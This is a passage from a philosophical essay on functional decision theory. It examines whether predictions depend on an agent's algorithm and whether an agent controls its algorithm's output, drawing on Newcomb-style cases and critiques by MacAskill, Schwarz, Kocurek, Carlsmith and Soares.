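Premise 1 concerns how a particular predictor works, which stories about predictors usually leave out. We learn that the driver is right 99 times in 100, but not how she does it. Applying FDT requires knowing this, because two predictors with the same record can call for different choices. A correspondent quoted in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that such problems need more detail. The correspondent suggested that FDT might be best seen as a way of supplying that detail, after which game theorists could get the right answer by their usual methods.

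Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both are computing it, as two calculators do when given the same sum. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo can both happen to be pink without this dependence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

### From an exact simulation to a passport

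The easiest case is a predictor who copies the agent's program and runs it on the input that the agent will later receive. If the program is deterministic, the copy returns the same output as the agent. The prediction therefore depends on the agent's output, and under FDT the agent should take one box.

The input has to match as well as the program. Suppose the agent can tell from its input whether it is running inside the predictor's computer. Its best policy is then to take one box when simulated and both boxes otherwise. The predictor runs the right program, but on a different input from the one the real agent gets. She sees the simulated agent take one box and fills box B, and the real agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

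A predictor can also use a different program with the same outputs. Quicksort and counting sort work differently but return the same sorted list, so they compute the same function, and subjunctive dependence is defined in terms of the function computed. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this, since their predictor doesn't implement the agent's decision function but has an accurate mental representation of it, which acts as a kind of twin of the agent. If her model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker, but FDT still advises taking one box when the stakes are as unequal as in Newcomb's problem.

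Matching outputs are not enough, however. A predictor who fills box B for everybody will have a perfect record as long as she only meets one-boxers. An agent who knew her method should take both boxes, because she would have filled box B whatever its function returned. Premise 1 therefore requires that her prediction would have been different if the agent's output had been different. (What it means to suppose that a function had another output is a problem for premise 2.)

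The driver in the desert is a harder case because she can judge only from the man's face and voice. She detects lies, and whether his promise is a lie depends on what he expects to do, which may not be what he will do. Her judgement depends on his output at the cash machine only if he worked out fairly accurately, while still in the desert, what he would do once he was safe, and his face showed it. In that case the man did the computing, and the driver resembles a scribe in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper who writes down whatever a calculator displays. But if he sincerely and wrongly believed that he would pay, he would have got his ride anyway, so a driver who is 99% accurate at detecting lies may be less accurate at predicting payment.

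Rescue is worth a thousand times what the man has to pay, so FDT advises paying even if returning "pay" raises the chance of rescue by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most people can probably forecast their own conduct at least that well. But if the driver picks people up based only on whether their jaw looks honest, his output doesn't affect whether she rescues him, however often she is right about people, and FDT advises keeping the money.

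William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that he will struggle to leave it behind. Either method creates a Newcomb problem as long as its predictions are better than chance. MacAskill concludes that FDT would take both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the intuition in favour of taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. He adds that this intuition never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

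FDT's defenders can accept the conclusion about nationality. If the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody English, a Scot gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. An English agent gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only box B. Several commenters on MacAskill's essay say that taking both is plainly right here, and it is hard to see what either agent would gain by leaving the $1,000. EDT also recommends taking both if the agent knows its nationality, since its choice is then no further evidence about what is in the box. MacAskill is right that FDT doesn't support one-boxing in general, but the nationality case makes doing so look like a mistake.

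The decision theorist Abram Demski, in a reply to the essay, is less sure that nationality is entirely independent of the agent's output. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that reading it is part of why one particular Scot takes both boxes. If his reasoning had come out differently, the other readers' reasoning might have too. The proportion of Scots who take one box could then be up to ten percentage points higher, but that might still be too small a change to alter the prediction.

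MacAskill also mentions a predictor who knows how the agent has acted before. Say she has watched it play 100 times and fills box B if it took one box more than 50 times. She has no model of its reasoning, but its algorithm produced every choice in her record. If each round presents the same input, the same output determines both the present choice and the record, and FDT advises taking one box. If the agent knows that this is round 101, its input is new, so it can return "both" without changing what it returned in the earlier rounds. It should then take both, unless a later prediction will use this round. An agent choosing a policy for a long series of rounds could do better by taking one box just over half the time. If that keeps box B full, its average winnings approach $1,000,500 a round.

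### The sudden jump and the two calculators

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT's advice would change at an arbitrary point. Take a physical process, S, that resembles the lesion. S tends to make people take one box, and it also tends to cause money to be in box B. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the player should take both boxes. Now suppose that S affects the box through another agent, who looks at S and puts the money in if she sees that S will make the player take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters will now take one box, because somebody is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that her involvement should matter. She could also be very unsophisticated, with little idea of what she is doing. Or S itself could become slightly more like a predictor at each step of a long series, and at some step a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two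 boxes to one.

For FDT, it matters whether something computes the agent's function. In his opening example, the person who spots S and knows what it tends to do has not computed that function, so an FDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she is there.

Demski and other commenters reply that the sudden switch happens under any theory that picks the best option. Someone who always books the cheaper of two hotels will switch as soon as one price passes the other. Demski adds that CDT's advice can also flip after a slight change in a coin's bias, if the coin determines which of two causal structures the agent is in. A sudden switch is therefore not a problem in itself. But the hotel prices change gradually, and we can say what they are. If dependence comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares hold, someone still has to explain what increases as a process turns into a predictor. Without that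 explanation, nobody can say where in MacAskill's series the advice should change.

MacAskill makes a more fundamental objection with an example of two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign whenever we would expect none and omits it whenever we would expect one. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the sign the other way round, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that the answer depends on how someone interprets the displays of two physical processes, and that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm either machine is "really" running.

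Whether a predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm would depend on how the simulation's symbols are interpreted. The agent should take one box if it did and both if it didn't. It doesn't help to count a process as running an algorithm whenever some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's steps, because there are far too many mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm, and an agent considering what would follow from a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too.

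Demski calls this "obviously a big challenge for FDT". He thinks he needs facts about which computation a system is running even apart from FDT, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. This gives him a reason to hope such facts exist, but doesn't show how to find them. He also agrees that a satisfactory account must not bring in the US economy.

A philosophy blogger restated the objection in June 2026, arguing that FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, because any other predictor computes a different function and nobody has said how that function would change if the agent's did. The blogger also considered a statistical version of FDT, in which the agent asks how well off it would expect to be if it learned that its algorithm returned a given option. But if the predictor only looks for a gene that inclines people to take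 both boxes, learning that its algorithm takes one box would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene. An agent following this version would therefore take one box and leave $1,000 behind for no benefit.

Counting only what the agent would learn about other algorithms doesn't help, because one algorithm's output can be evidence about another's even when changing the first wouldn't change the second. In a variant of the smoking case, the lesion is harmless, but a computer program checks who has it, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Learning that one's own algorithm returns "don't smoke" would then be good news about what the program had returned. The agent would therefore give up smoking, which is the advice that FDT's defenders criticize EDT for giving.

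### Two ways to test for dependence

A 2020 reply proposes a test of whether a correlation would survive a change to the agent's source code. The prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that nobody could break by choosing the agent's program. Suppose that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor goes by eye colour. This correlation fails the test, because a designer could give a brown-eyed agent a program that always takes both boxes, and the predictor would still fill box B. If the predictor studies the program itself, her prediction will change when the designer changes the program.

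This test gives the expected answer for nationality and doesn't require anyone to interpret a minus sign. But it treats the agent as a designer who chooses a program before the game begins, and the man at the cash machine isn't choosing his program. A defender of the synchronic argument can use the test to find out what depends on the man's output. But a defender who says he should pay because a designer would have installed a paying program is again judging the choice ex ante, from before the ride.

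Pragmatic FDT, which a published decision theorist proposed in July 2026, stays closer to the agent's own position. It replaces the question whether two algorithms are the same with whether someone can build a translation between them. Let *f* be the function from the agent's situations to its actions, and *g* the function that some other process computes. A translation *φ* pairs the inputs of *f* with those of *g*, and likewise their outputs. The two functions match under *φ* if

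$$g(\varphi(x))=\varphi(f(x))$$

for every input *x* that matters to the decision. In words, translating the agent's situation and running the other process gives the same result as running the agent and translating its action. The agent then takes four steps.

1. It works out which action CDT recommends and what that action is worth, and keeps this as its default.
2. It searches for parts of the world that probably match its own decision process under some translation.
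3. For each candidate, it finds the function from inputs to actions that would have the highest expected utility if choosing it also set the matching process. It weights this by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
4. It adopts the best such function if that beats the default. If none does, it follows CDT.

The two calculators are easy to match. The translation keeps the question the same and reverses the sign of the answer, so "2 + 2" gives 4 on one machine and −4 on the other. The agent doesn't have to settle what the minus sign means in the foreign country. Similarly, if a predictor's simulation prints "deux boîtes" when the agent would take two boxes, the agent only needs to know which output corresponds to which choice.

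The US economy doesn't count as running the agent's algorithm because nobody has found a translation between the two that an agent could use. Someone with a complete record of both could perhaps match them up afterwards, but the agent needs to be able to work out beforehand what would follow from each output. MacAskill could still say that no fact makes one translation the true one. Pragmatic FDT answers that ordinary engineering standards are enough. People can compare the code, test both processes on a wide range of inputs to look for differences in their outputs, and run randomised trials to check whether a predictor is relying on something superficial.

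A predictor who uses only nationality fails such a test. What the agent's function returns has no effect on whether the agent is Scottish, so the search finds no match and the agent takes both boxes by default. If Scots noticed how she made her predictions, they would all start taking both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 each until she caught on.

With a more promising predictor, the weighting in the third step supplies the gradual quantity that MacAskill's series seemed to lack. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, let *r* be the agent's probability that the match is real, and suppose that a matching predictor is 99% accurate. If the match is real, taking one box is better by $979,000. If it isn't, taking one box is worse by $1,000, whatever the chance that box B is full. One-boxing is therefore better when

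$$979{,}000\,r>1{,}000\,(1-r)$$

that is, when *r* is greater than 1 in 980. If box B could hold only $2,000, *r* would have to exceed 51%. The advice still jumps, but it does so where a probability crosses a threshold set by the stakes.

This calculation compares both actions under the same assumptions about the match, and the four steps need to do the same. If the agent read the first step literally and was already confident that box B was full, it would value CDT's action at about $1,001,000, which one-boxing could never beat, however accurate the predictor was.

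A time-slice theorist should find pragmatic FDT attractive, because everything in it depends on what the agent believes now about how the predictor works. Two momentary agents with the same beliefs and aims get the same advice, even if one is facing a simulator and the other a fraud. The drawback is that premise 1 becomes relative to what the agent can discover. A hitchhiker who can't work out how the driver reads people, and has no good reason to suspect that she runs his algorithm, will keep the money even if the driver was modelling him perfectly.

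### The father who faced the same choice

The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't require a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory, so an agent's output might matter where nobody has heard of the agent. Schwarz draws an awkward consequence from this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, with a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born, and he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children.

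Suppose a childless life is worth $1,000,000, a life with children $100,000 and never existing $0, and there is a 99% chance that the agent's father chose as the agent does. Having children then has an expected value of $99,000, and staying childless $10,000. A CDT agent takes his own existence as given, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and stays childless.

Some defenders of FDT call the comparison in Procreation unfair because the CDT agent has a father who followed FDT. If every father used the same theory as his son, few CDT agents would exist, since CDT advises against having children. A commenter objected to Schwarz that the story needs an endless line of fathers, each of whom had children only because his own father did. Schwarz answered that he didn't mean the case to be deterministic, so a father might have had children even if FDT advised against it. He also told the commenter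 that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

Premise 1 depends on whether the father computed the same function as his son on the same input. The father had different memories and lived in a different time, so on a strict reading of FDT's formula they aren't connected, and the son should stay childless. But a strict reading would also rule out a connection between an agent and most human judges, who have only a rough model of the agent. It would even disconnect Yudkowsky and Soares's gym-goer from her self next week, who will have a week's more memories. If an approximate match is enough in those cases, it could be enough for the father.

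FDT's advice then depends heavily on how likely the match is. Suppose there is a probability *d* that the father's choice would match whatever the son chose, and that otherwise the son would exist regardless. Having children is worth $100,000, and staying childless is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *d*), so FDT advises having children only if *d* is above 90%. The son has little evidence for a probability that high. He knows that his father had a child, but people who have never heard of FDT often have children too. Schwarz can stipulate better evidence, and FDT will then give the advice he describes.

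Under Hedden's principle of Impartiality, an earlier self has no special standing, so a time-slice theorist can't exclude the father merely because he is a different person. If the man at the cash machine can take account of what his earlier self worked out in the desert because they share a function, he must also take account of anyone else who shares it just as closely.

To avoid this, Schwarz suggests a narrower supposition: the agent could ask what would be true if he were the kind of agent who chooses a given act, instead of what would be true if FDT recommended it. His father's choice would then stay the same, while a predictor who had studied the agent could still respond to the kind of agent he is. But a predictor can only study a disposition the agent already has when the predictor makes her prediction. A momentary agent choosing later would need a reason to think that its present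 choice settles that earlier disposition, and a shared function was supposed to provide that reason.

### When the predictor uses something else

If premise 1 fails, changing the output in the agent's model no longer changes the prediction. FDT then recommends the same action as CDT, unless the output affects something else. This holds even when the agent would have been glad to commit beforehand.

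Suppose that the driver can't read faces, and rescues only people who wear the badge of a club whose members have signed an enforceable contract to pay. The man would have joined before setting out if he had been able to, but he never did, and the driver stopped only because she saw a badge he had found in the sand. She would have rescued him whatever his algorithm returned at the cash machine. Subjunctive dependence therefore gives a momentary agent who understands how she made her decision no reason to act as if he had signed, though gratitude or honesty may give him a reason to pay.

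## Checking that the agent controls what its algorithm outputs

Suppose premise 1 is true in the way most favourable to the argument. The driver scanned the man's brain in the desert, extracted his decision algorithm and ran it on the input "safe in the city, cash machine ahead". The algorithm returned "pay". The man now stands at the cash machine, running the same algorithm on the same input. According to premise 2, he controls what it returns, and therefore also what the driver found when she ran it.

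To use this control, he has to compare what would happen if his algorithm returned "pay" with what would happen if it returned "keep the money". But the algorithm is a mathematical function. If it returns "pay" for this input, it does so as surely as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336, and there is no possible situation in which it returns "keep the money". So one of his two suppositions is a counterpossible, a supposition of something impossible, and he won't know which one until he has finished deciding.

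### Supposing that a function returns something else

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the difficulty for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will select exactly one action, so it seems meaningless to ask what would happen if it selected another, but it has to evaluate the alternatives in order to choose. Some counterpossibles do seem easy to judge. For example, if P equalled NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This conditional would still sound right after someone had proved that P and NP are different.

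Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians are comfortable discussing what would follow if an open conjecture were false, and that an FDT agent only needs to judge a narrow range of cases, such as how a prediction would change if its output did. But a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't yet know which answer is impossible, whereas Fiona, an FDT agent, is almost certain that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still has to work out what would happen if it took two.

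Schwarz raises several worries about this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The first is that everything follows from an impossibility. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. If Fiona reasoned this way from "FDT takes both boxes", she could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square, so she would have no way to compare her options.

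Soares and Fallenstein show how this can go wrong in a version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. The program has full descriptions of its environment and itself. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, where exploiting the other player is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2 and mutual defection 1, it finds no proof that either action yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

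The same procedure can give a wrong answer when it assesses a simpler agent that always returns "low". Suppose that "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that this agent never returns "medium". Since a false statement implies anything, it can also prove that if the agent returns "medium", the payoff is 3. If it checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the agent's best action.

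The procedure avoids this mistake when it assesses itself. Suppose it could prove that it will not take some action. It could then prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so it would take either this action or another that provably does the same. Taking this action would make its proof wrong, which can't happen if its arithmetic is sound. So unless it is going to get the best outcome anyway, there is no action it can prove it won't take.

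This supports premise 2 by showing that a program can reason about each of its possible outputs without every statement following from the assumption, provided that it can't rule any of them out beforehand. But the procedure needs a device that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. It also can't handle environments that involve chance. An agent that maximises expected utility would need probabilities conditional on its function returning a particular output, even if the probability of returning that output is zero.

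Schwarz's second worry is that those probabilities may be incoherent. Fiona could remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that FDT takes both boxes. But basic arithmetic implies that FDT takes one box, so she would be certain of some facts and give no credence to something that follows from them, which breaks the rules of probability. She could instead stop being certain of arithmetic, but an agent who is no longer sure whether 0 equals 1 can't calculate anything. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because the theorem assumes that suppositions leave an agent with coherent probabilities.

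He also asks what Fiona should hold fixed. Suppose box B can contain at most $500, while box A still holds $1,000. Fiona should obviously take both boxes. But a function that takes both boxes here might also keep the money at the cash machine. If she imagines the two outputs changing together, she will leave the $1,000 behind to protect her chance of being rescued from a desert. To avoid this, she has to hold FDT's output at the cash machine fixed while she changes its output here. The idea of a different output doesn't imply this restriction, so someone has to build it into her model.

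### Whichever algorithm I have, or this very one

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek replies that most agents don't need counterpossibles. His reply depends on an ambiguity in "my decision algorithm". If a bus fare is $7, the fare could have been $5, because "the fare" can refer to whatever the company charges, but the number seven could not have been the number five. Similarly, "my algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm I have (the de dicto reading) or the very function I actually have (the de re reading). Only the de re reading produces an impossible supposition. On the de dicto reading, the man at the cash machine supposes that he had an algorithm that returns "keep the money", and plenty of possible people have one.

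Kocurek argues that the de dicto reading still yields the advice that FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case. If the agent had an algorithm that took both boxes, the predictor would probably have noticed, whereas having an algorithm that chose smoking would not have made the agent more likely to have the lesion. Kocurek favours CDT and accepts these verdicts only for the sake of argument. The de dicto reading also suits people better, since they rarely know which function describes their decision-making. What a particular function would return matters only to someone who is sure that the function is theirs.

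The two readings come together for an agent that is certain it would have the same function whatever that function returned. Let *δ* be the function the agent actually has, and let *δ̂* be whichever function it has in the situation it is considering. With a double bar for "on the supposition that", Kocurek's condition amounts to

$$P(\hat{\delta}=\delta \,\|\, \hat{\delta}\text{ returns }a)=P(\hat{\delta}=\delta \,\|\, \delta\text{ returns }a)=1$$

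People seldom meet this condition. Someone might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and so might a decision theorist with complete faith in one theory. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is a more natural example, and such agents originally motivated FDT. FDT's supporters also tend to ask what FDT recommends, which suggests they have in mind an agent that knows it runs FDT.

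Knowing the code isn't quite enough to meet the condition, however. A passenger who knows the fare is $7 can still consider what she would do if it were $5, and a program that knows its code can consider what would have happened if its developers had written something else. But the program has to work out what its actual code returns, not choose what its developers write, so the de re reading fits its deliberation better.

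For agents of this kind, Kocurek offers a way to make sense of counterpossibles. The first step deals with incoherent probabilities by separating the agent's logical words from those a theorist uses to describe the agent. A logician who rejects the law of excluded middle may be less than certain of "A or not A". A theorist who uses "not" classically can still describe this logician with ordinary probabilities, because the two mean different things by the word. Similarly, an agent can suppose something contradictory in its own language while the theorist's description of its probabilities remains coherent.

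The second step treats a counterpossible as a shift in what words mean. To suppose that *δ* returns "keep the money", the agent considers interpretations on which "*δ* returns 'keep the money'" is true, and checks what else is true on them. The supposition doesn't entail everything, because the sentence can be consistent once it is reinterpreted. Kocurek accepts that there are a vast number of interpretations, and that context has to determine which are reasonable.

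The outcome depends on that choice. Let "*δ*" stand for some other function that returns "keep the money". According to the driver's record, she ran *δ* in the desert. If the new meaning applies to her record as well, she found a man who wouldn't pay and left him there. If it applies only to the calculation at the cash machine, she rescued him and he is $1,000 richer. FDT requires the first interpretation, while CDT is compatible with the second. Kocurek's account makes both intelligible, but anyone who uses it still has to explain why the first is the right one for making a decision.

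### Supposing that one were a different kind of agent

Schwarz's proposal that an agent should suppose itself to be a different kind of agent would also avoid the impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why one variant doesn't help. In this variant, an agent with function *d* asks what would happen if she used another function, *f*. But the predictor has studied *d*, so for the prediction to change, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* does so as though it behaved like *f*, which brings back the original difficulty.

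The difficulty doesn't arise if the agent imagines having had *f* all along, because the predictor would then have studied *f*. But this supposition is about the agent before the prediction.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents the theory that an agent follows as an ordinary variable, *D*, which could have had a different value. In the paper's model of Newcomb's problem, *D* affects the agent's act and can also affect the prediction, for example because followers of different theories differ in their eye movements or neural activity. The act does not affect the prediction, because the act comes later.

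Sjölander then imagines a policy-maker who can impose one theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and asks which would make people best off on average. Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and *Δ* the amount by which imposing a two-boxing theory instead of a one-boxing theory raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Two-boxing gains *x* and loses *zΔ* on average, so the policy-maker should impose it only if

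$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing is better when *Δ* is above 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate and responds fully to the imposed theory, *Δ* is 0.98 and one-boxing is far better. If she bases her prediction only on the agent's age, sex and education, *Δ* is zero and two-boxing is better.

Sjölander's model gives a clear meaning to the claim that a prediction depends on an agent's decision theory, without supposing that any false mathematical statement is true. But the policy-maker, like a designer who chooses the agent's program before the game begins, acts before the predictor takes her measurements. An agent that takes one box because the policy-maker or the designer would have wanted it to is judging its choice ex ante, and premise 2 plays no part in justifying that choice.

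*Why would you do that?* (Schwarz 2019), whose target is CDT, gives a reason to doubt that an agent can decide, at the moment of choice, what kind of agent it is. Suppose a woman is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. To evaluate going there, she has to imagine a situation in which she goes. If she imagines one in which going makes sense for her, she is not afraid of heights in it and enjoys the view. That may well be better than staying away afraid, so CDT recommends going. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate turns down a book review because he knows he will never finish it. If he had accepted for good reasons, he would have been more conscientious and would have finished it, so CDT recommends accepting. Both recommendations are bad because they treat motives as something the agent can choose.

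The man at the cash machine makes a similar mistake if he pays because honest people get rescued. He is imagining a person with a different character, whose face the driver would have read differently, and attributing the benefits of that character to his payment.

Holding the agent's motives fixed isn't straightforward either. The woman would then walk to the cliff edge although she had every reason not to, presumably because of some glitch in her brain. She would soon turn round, puzzled, and consult a doctor. A commenter suggested stipulating that people act for reasons and that those reasons keep motivating them until they have finished. Schwarz wondered what the woman would then say if asked why she was going to the cliff.

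The de re reading of FDT avoids giving the agent new motives. Fiona's beliefs and utilities are part of her function's input, so they stay the same when she imagines a different output. The output is the right thing for a momentary agent to vary, because its deliberation produces the output and not its character. But this reading requires an impossible supposition. The contingent readings are easier to understand, but they change the prediction by changing what the agent was already like.

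### Writing on a distant whiteboard

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) tries to show that a fact can be settled in advance and still be up to the agent. His main example is a deterministic AI system that cares only about its own money. Someone copies it, moves the copy far away, and gives both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

Whatever one system does, its copy does too. If the system writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on its copy's whiteboard, which may be light-years away. The system can't make the two boards differ, whether it acts on a whim or follows an elaborate chain of reasoning. Carlsmith concludes that the system controls what its copy writes, although no signal passes between them, and that it should send the million.

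Under CDT, the system should take the $1,000. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its copy will cooperate, its expected payoff under CDT is $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. Carlsmith objects that the system should expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates, not $10,000, because its copy will have cooperated as well.

Carlsmith extends the argument to the past by supposing that the copying takes place on Monday and the choice on Friday. The system's state on Monday, the rules by which it develops and the inputs it will receive already determine what it will do on Friday. If it cooperates on Friday, it was always true that Monday's system would develop into one that cooperates. Anyone could check this afterwards by running an untouched copy from Monday. The system doesn't change Monday in the way that someone changes what is in a fridge, but in a deterministic world it can't change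 the future in that way either, since there is only one future and it was always going to happen.

The argument relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. Opponents of compatibilism often argue that if the past and the laws of nature determine an act, then being free to act otherwise would mean being free to choose the past or the laws, which they consider absurd. Carlsmith accepts the inference but doesn't consider the conclusion absurd. If the system is free to choose, and only one choice fits its past, then in some sense it chooses which past it had.

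This standard may count too much as control, since smoking is also correlated with having the lesion, and smokers don't choose their lesions. Carlsmith tests for control by imagining the choice made repeatedly for play money, in any way and for any reason. Against a good enough predictor, the million appears every time the player takes one box, however the player arrived at the choice. In the smoking case, someone who refrained a million times in a row would have to be born without the lesion a million times, even if half the population has it. Carlsmith suspects that the correlation between smoking and the lesion would not survive this kind of experimentation. He grants that the sense of control weakens once the two systems differ a little, because their whims would soon diverge, so the argument depends heavily on exact copying.

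Carlsmith is confident that CDT is wrong but leans only weakly towards EDT, and his essay doesn't defend FDT. He speaks of control wherever a correlation is robust enough, without asking whether two systems compute the same function. The essay therefore supports the idea that an agent can control something already settled, but doesn't show that this control comes from subjunctive dependence.

One of Carlsmith's readers objected that only one outcome is really possible. If both systems in fact defect, the system's program rules out its cooperating, so the description of the case implies both "if you had cooperated, your copy would have cooperated" and "if you had cooperated, your copy would still have defected". This is the same as Schwarz's first worry. The best answer is that a system that is still deliberating hasn't worked out what its program returns, so both matching outcomes are open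 to it. It can know that the outputs will match without knowing what they will be. The proof-searching program was in this position when it chose to cooperate.

### Is control of a single act any better founded?

Defenders of FDT often reply to critics of premise 2 that CDT faces the same problem. In a deterministic world, the man's reaching for his wallet was as fixed as the output of his algorithm. If CDT allows him to consider what would happen if he didn't reach for it, CDT's supporters can't object to FDT merely because it requires him to consider a different output. FDT differs from CDT in treating a type of act, wherever it occurs, as under his control, rather than a single physical act.

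This parity argument has some merit. In a deterministic world, a person could have acted differently only if the laws of nature or the distant past had been different. Schwarz, who supports CDT, calls this a notorious problem and says that every answer about which would have been different "leads to trouble". Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT needs a model in which the agent's act is a single variable. But a detailed description of a computer contains only transistors, and nobody has given a general way to identify which part counts as the act, particularly if the agent is spread across several machines.

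Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that CDT also requires supposing something impossible. Suppose Carl takes both boxes against a perfect predictor and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only one, he says he would have left with nothing. He is imagining that his act changes while his decision function, and the prediction based on it, stay the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336.

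They think this also leads Carl to choose badly. In their version of a well-known story, Death has perfectly predicted whether Carl will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. For $1, Carl can buy a coin that even Death can't predict, and letting it pick the city would give him a 50% chance of surviving. Carl treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he values one of the cities as though it already gave him at least a 50% chance. He declines the coin, even though he knows Death will find him. According to Schwarz, most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

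Schwarz also denies that CDT requires imagining anything impossible. When we ask what would happen if you took one box, we consider a situation in which your decision function returns one box. Such agents are possible, so the supposition is false but not mathematically impossible. This is Kocurek's de dicto reading, applied to CDT. If the agent is a program that is certain of its code, it can instead suppose that a cosmic ray flips a bit on the way to its robotic arm, so that the code returns "both" but the arm takes one box, which is unlikely but possible.

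So the parity argument fails as far as logic is concerned, because there is always a possible situation for CDT to evaluate, but not for FDT on its de re reading. However, the CDT agent has to imagine either a different program or a malfunction, and these are much like the two options that Schwarz found unsatisfactory in the cliff-edge case. The argument does succeed against anyone who says that an output can't be up to the agent simply because it is already fixed, since the same would be true of every act in a deterministic world.

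Even then, it only removes an objection and doesn't show that the prediction would change with the output. An engineer can find out what a button does by having a robot repeatedly press it and leave it alone, but nobody can make a given function return a different output for comparison. An experimenter can install a different function and see whether the prediction changes, but this tests Sjölander's variable *D*, not the output of a given function.

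A defender of premise 2 needs no such experiment for an exact copy. The same function returns the same output for the same input, whatever that output is, so an agent that imagines the two outputs differing makes a logical mistake. If the predictor uses some other method, the outputs aren't logically guaranteed to match, and Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that questions about how her algorithm would change have meaningful answers. Premise 2 is therefore much better supported for the scanned man and for Carlsmith's AI system than for an ordinary hitchhiker whose driver can only study his face.

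### The man or the algorithm

Even an exact scan leaves open the question of who is in control. Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, replied to Carlsmith in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* that this control is less mysterious than Carlsmith's essay suggests. He argues that if two identical systems receive identical inputs, there is no further fact about which of them is "you". The word refers to both, so it is unsurprising that you act in two places.

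Most predictors, however, share only a small part of an agent. Soares imagines a predictor called Omicron, who can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you would take one box. Omicron has worked through your decision algorithm, but not your memories, sense of humour or sensations. When Carlsmith asked whether Soares at least controls the algorithm's output, Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me". However hard he tries, he can't make his decision theory favour two boxes. He allows that the distinction between agent and algorithm matters less for someone still torn between theories, because more of that person's character goes into the choice.

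Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, made a related suggestion in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm, rather than as one instance that controls the others, because an agent's policy determines which instances exist as well as how they act.

This is awkward for a defence that starts from momentary agents. The man at the cash machine is one instance, at one time, with a particular set of beliefs. If "the agent" in premise 2 means him, then on Soares's account he doesn't control what the driver found. If it means the algorithm, the premise may be true, but an algorithm isn't a momentary agent and has no money to pay the driver with.

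The defender can give up the word "control". Carlsmith isn't attached to it either, and said in reply to a comment that what matters is which decision theory to follow. The man could reason that the driver's scan produced the same conclusion he reaches now, so he should prefer whichever conclusion is best if the scan produced it too. This reasoning requires only beliefs he has at the cash machine, so a time-slice theorist can consider it. But premise 2 was meant to give him a reason based on what he controls. In its weaker form, it is a claim about how he ought to compare his options, and a causal decision theorist can reject that claim while accepting every fact about the scan.

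## Checking whether the agent may set aside what it has seen

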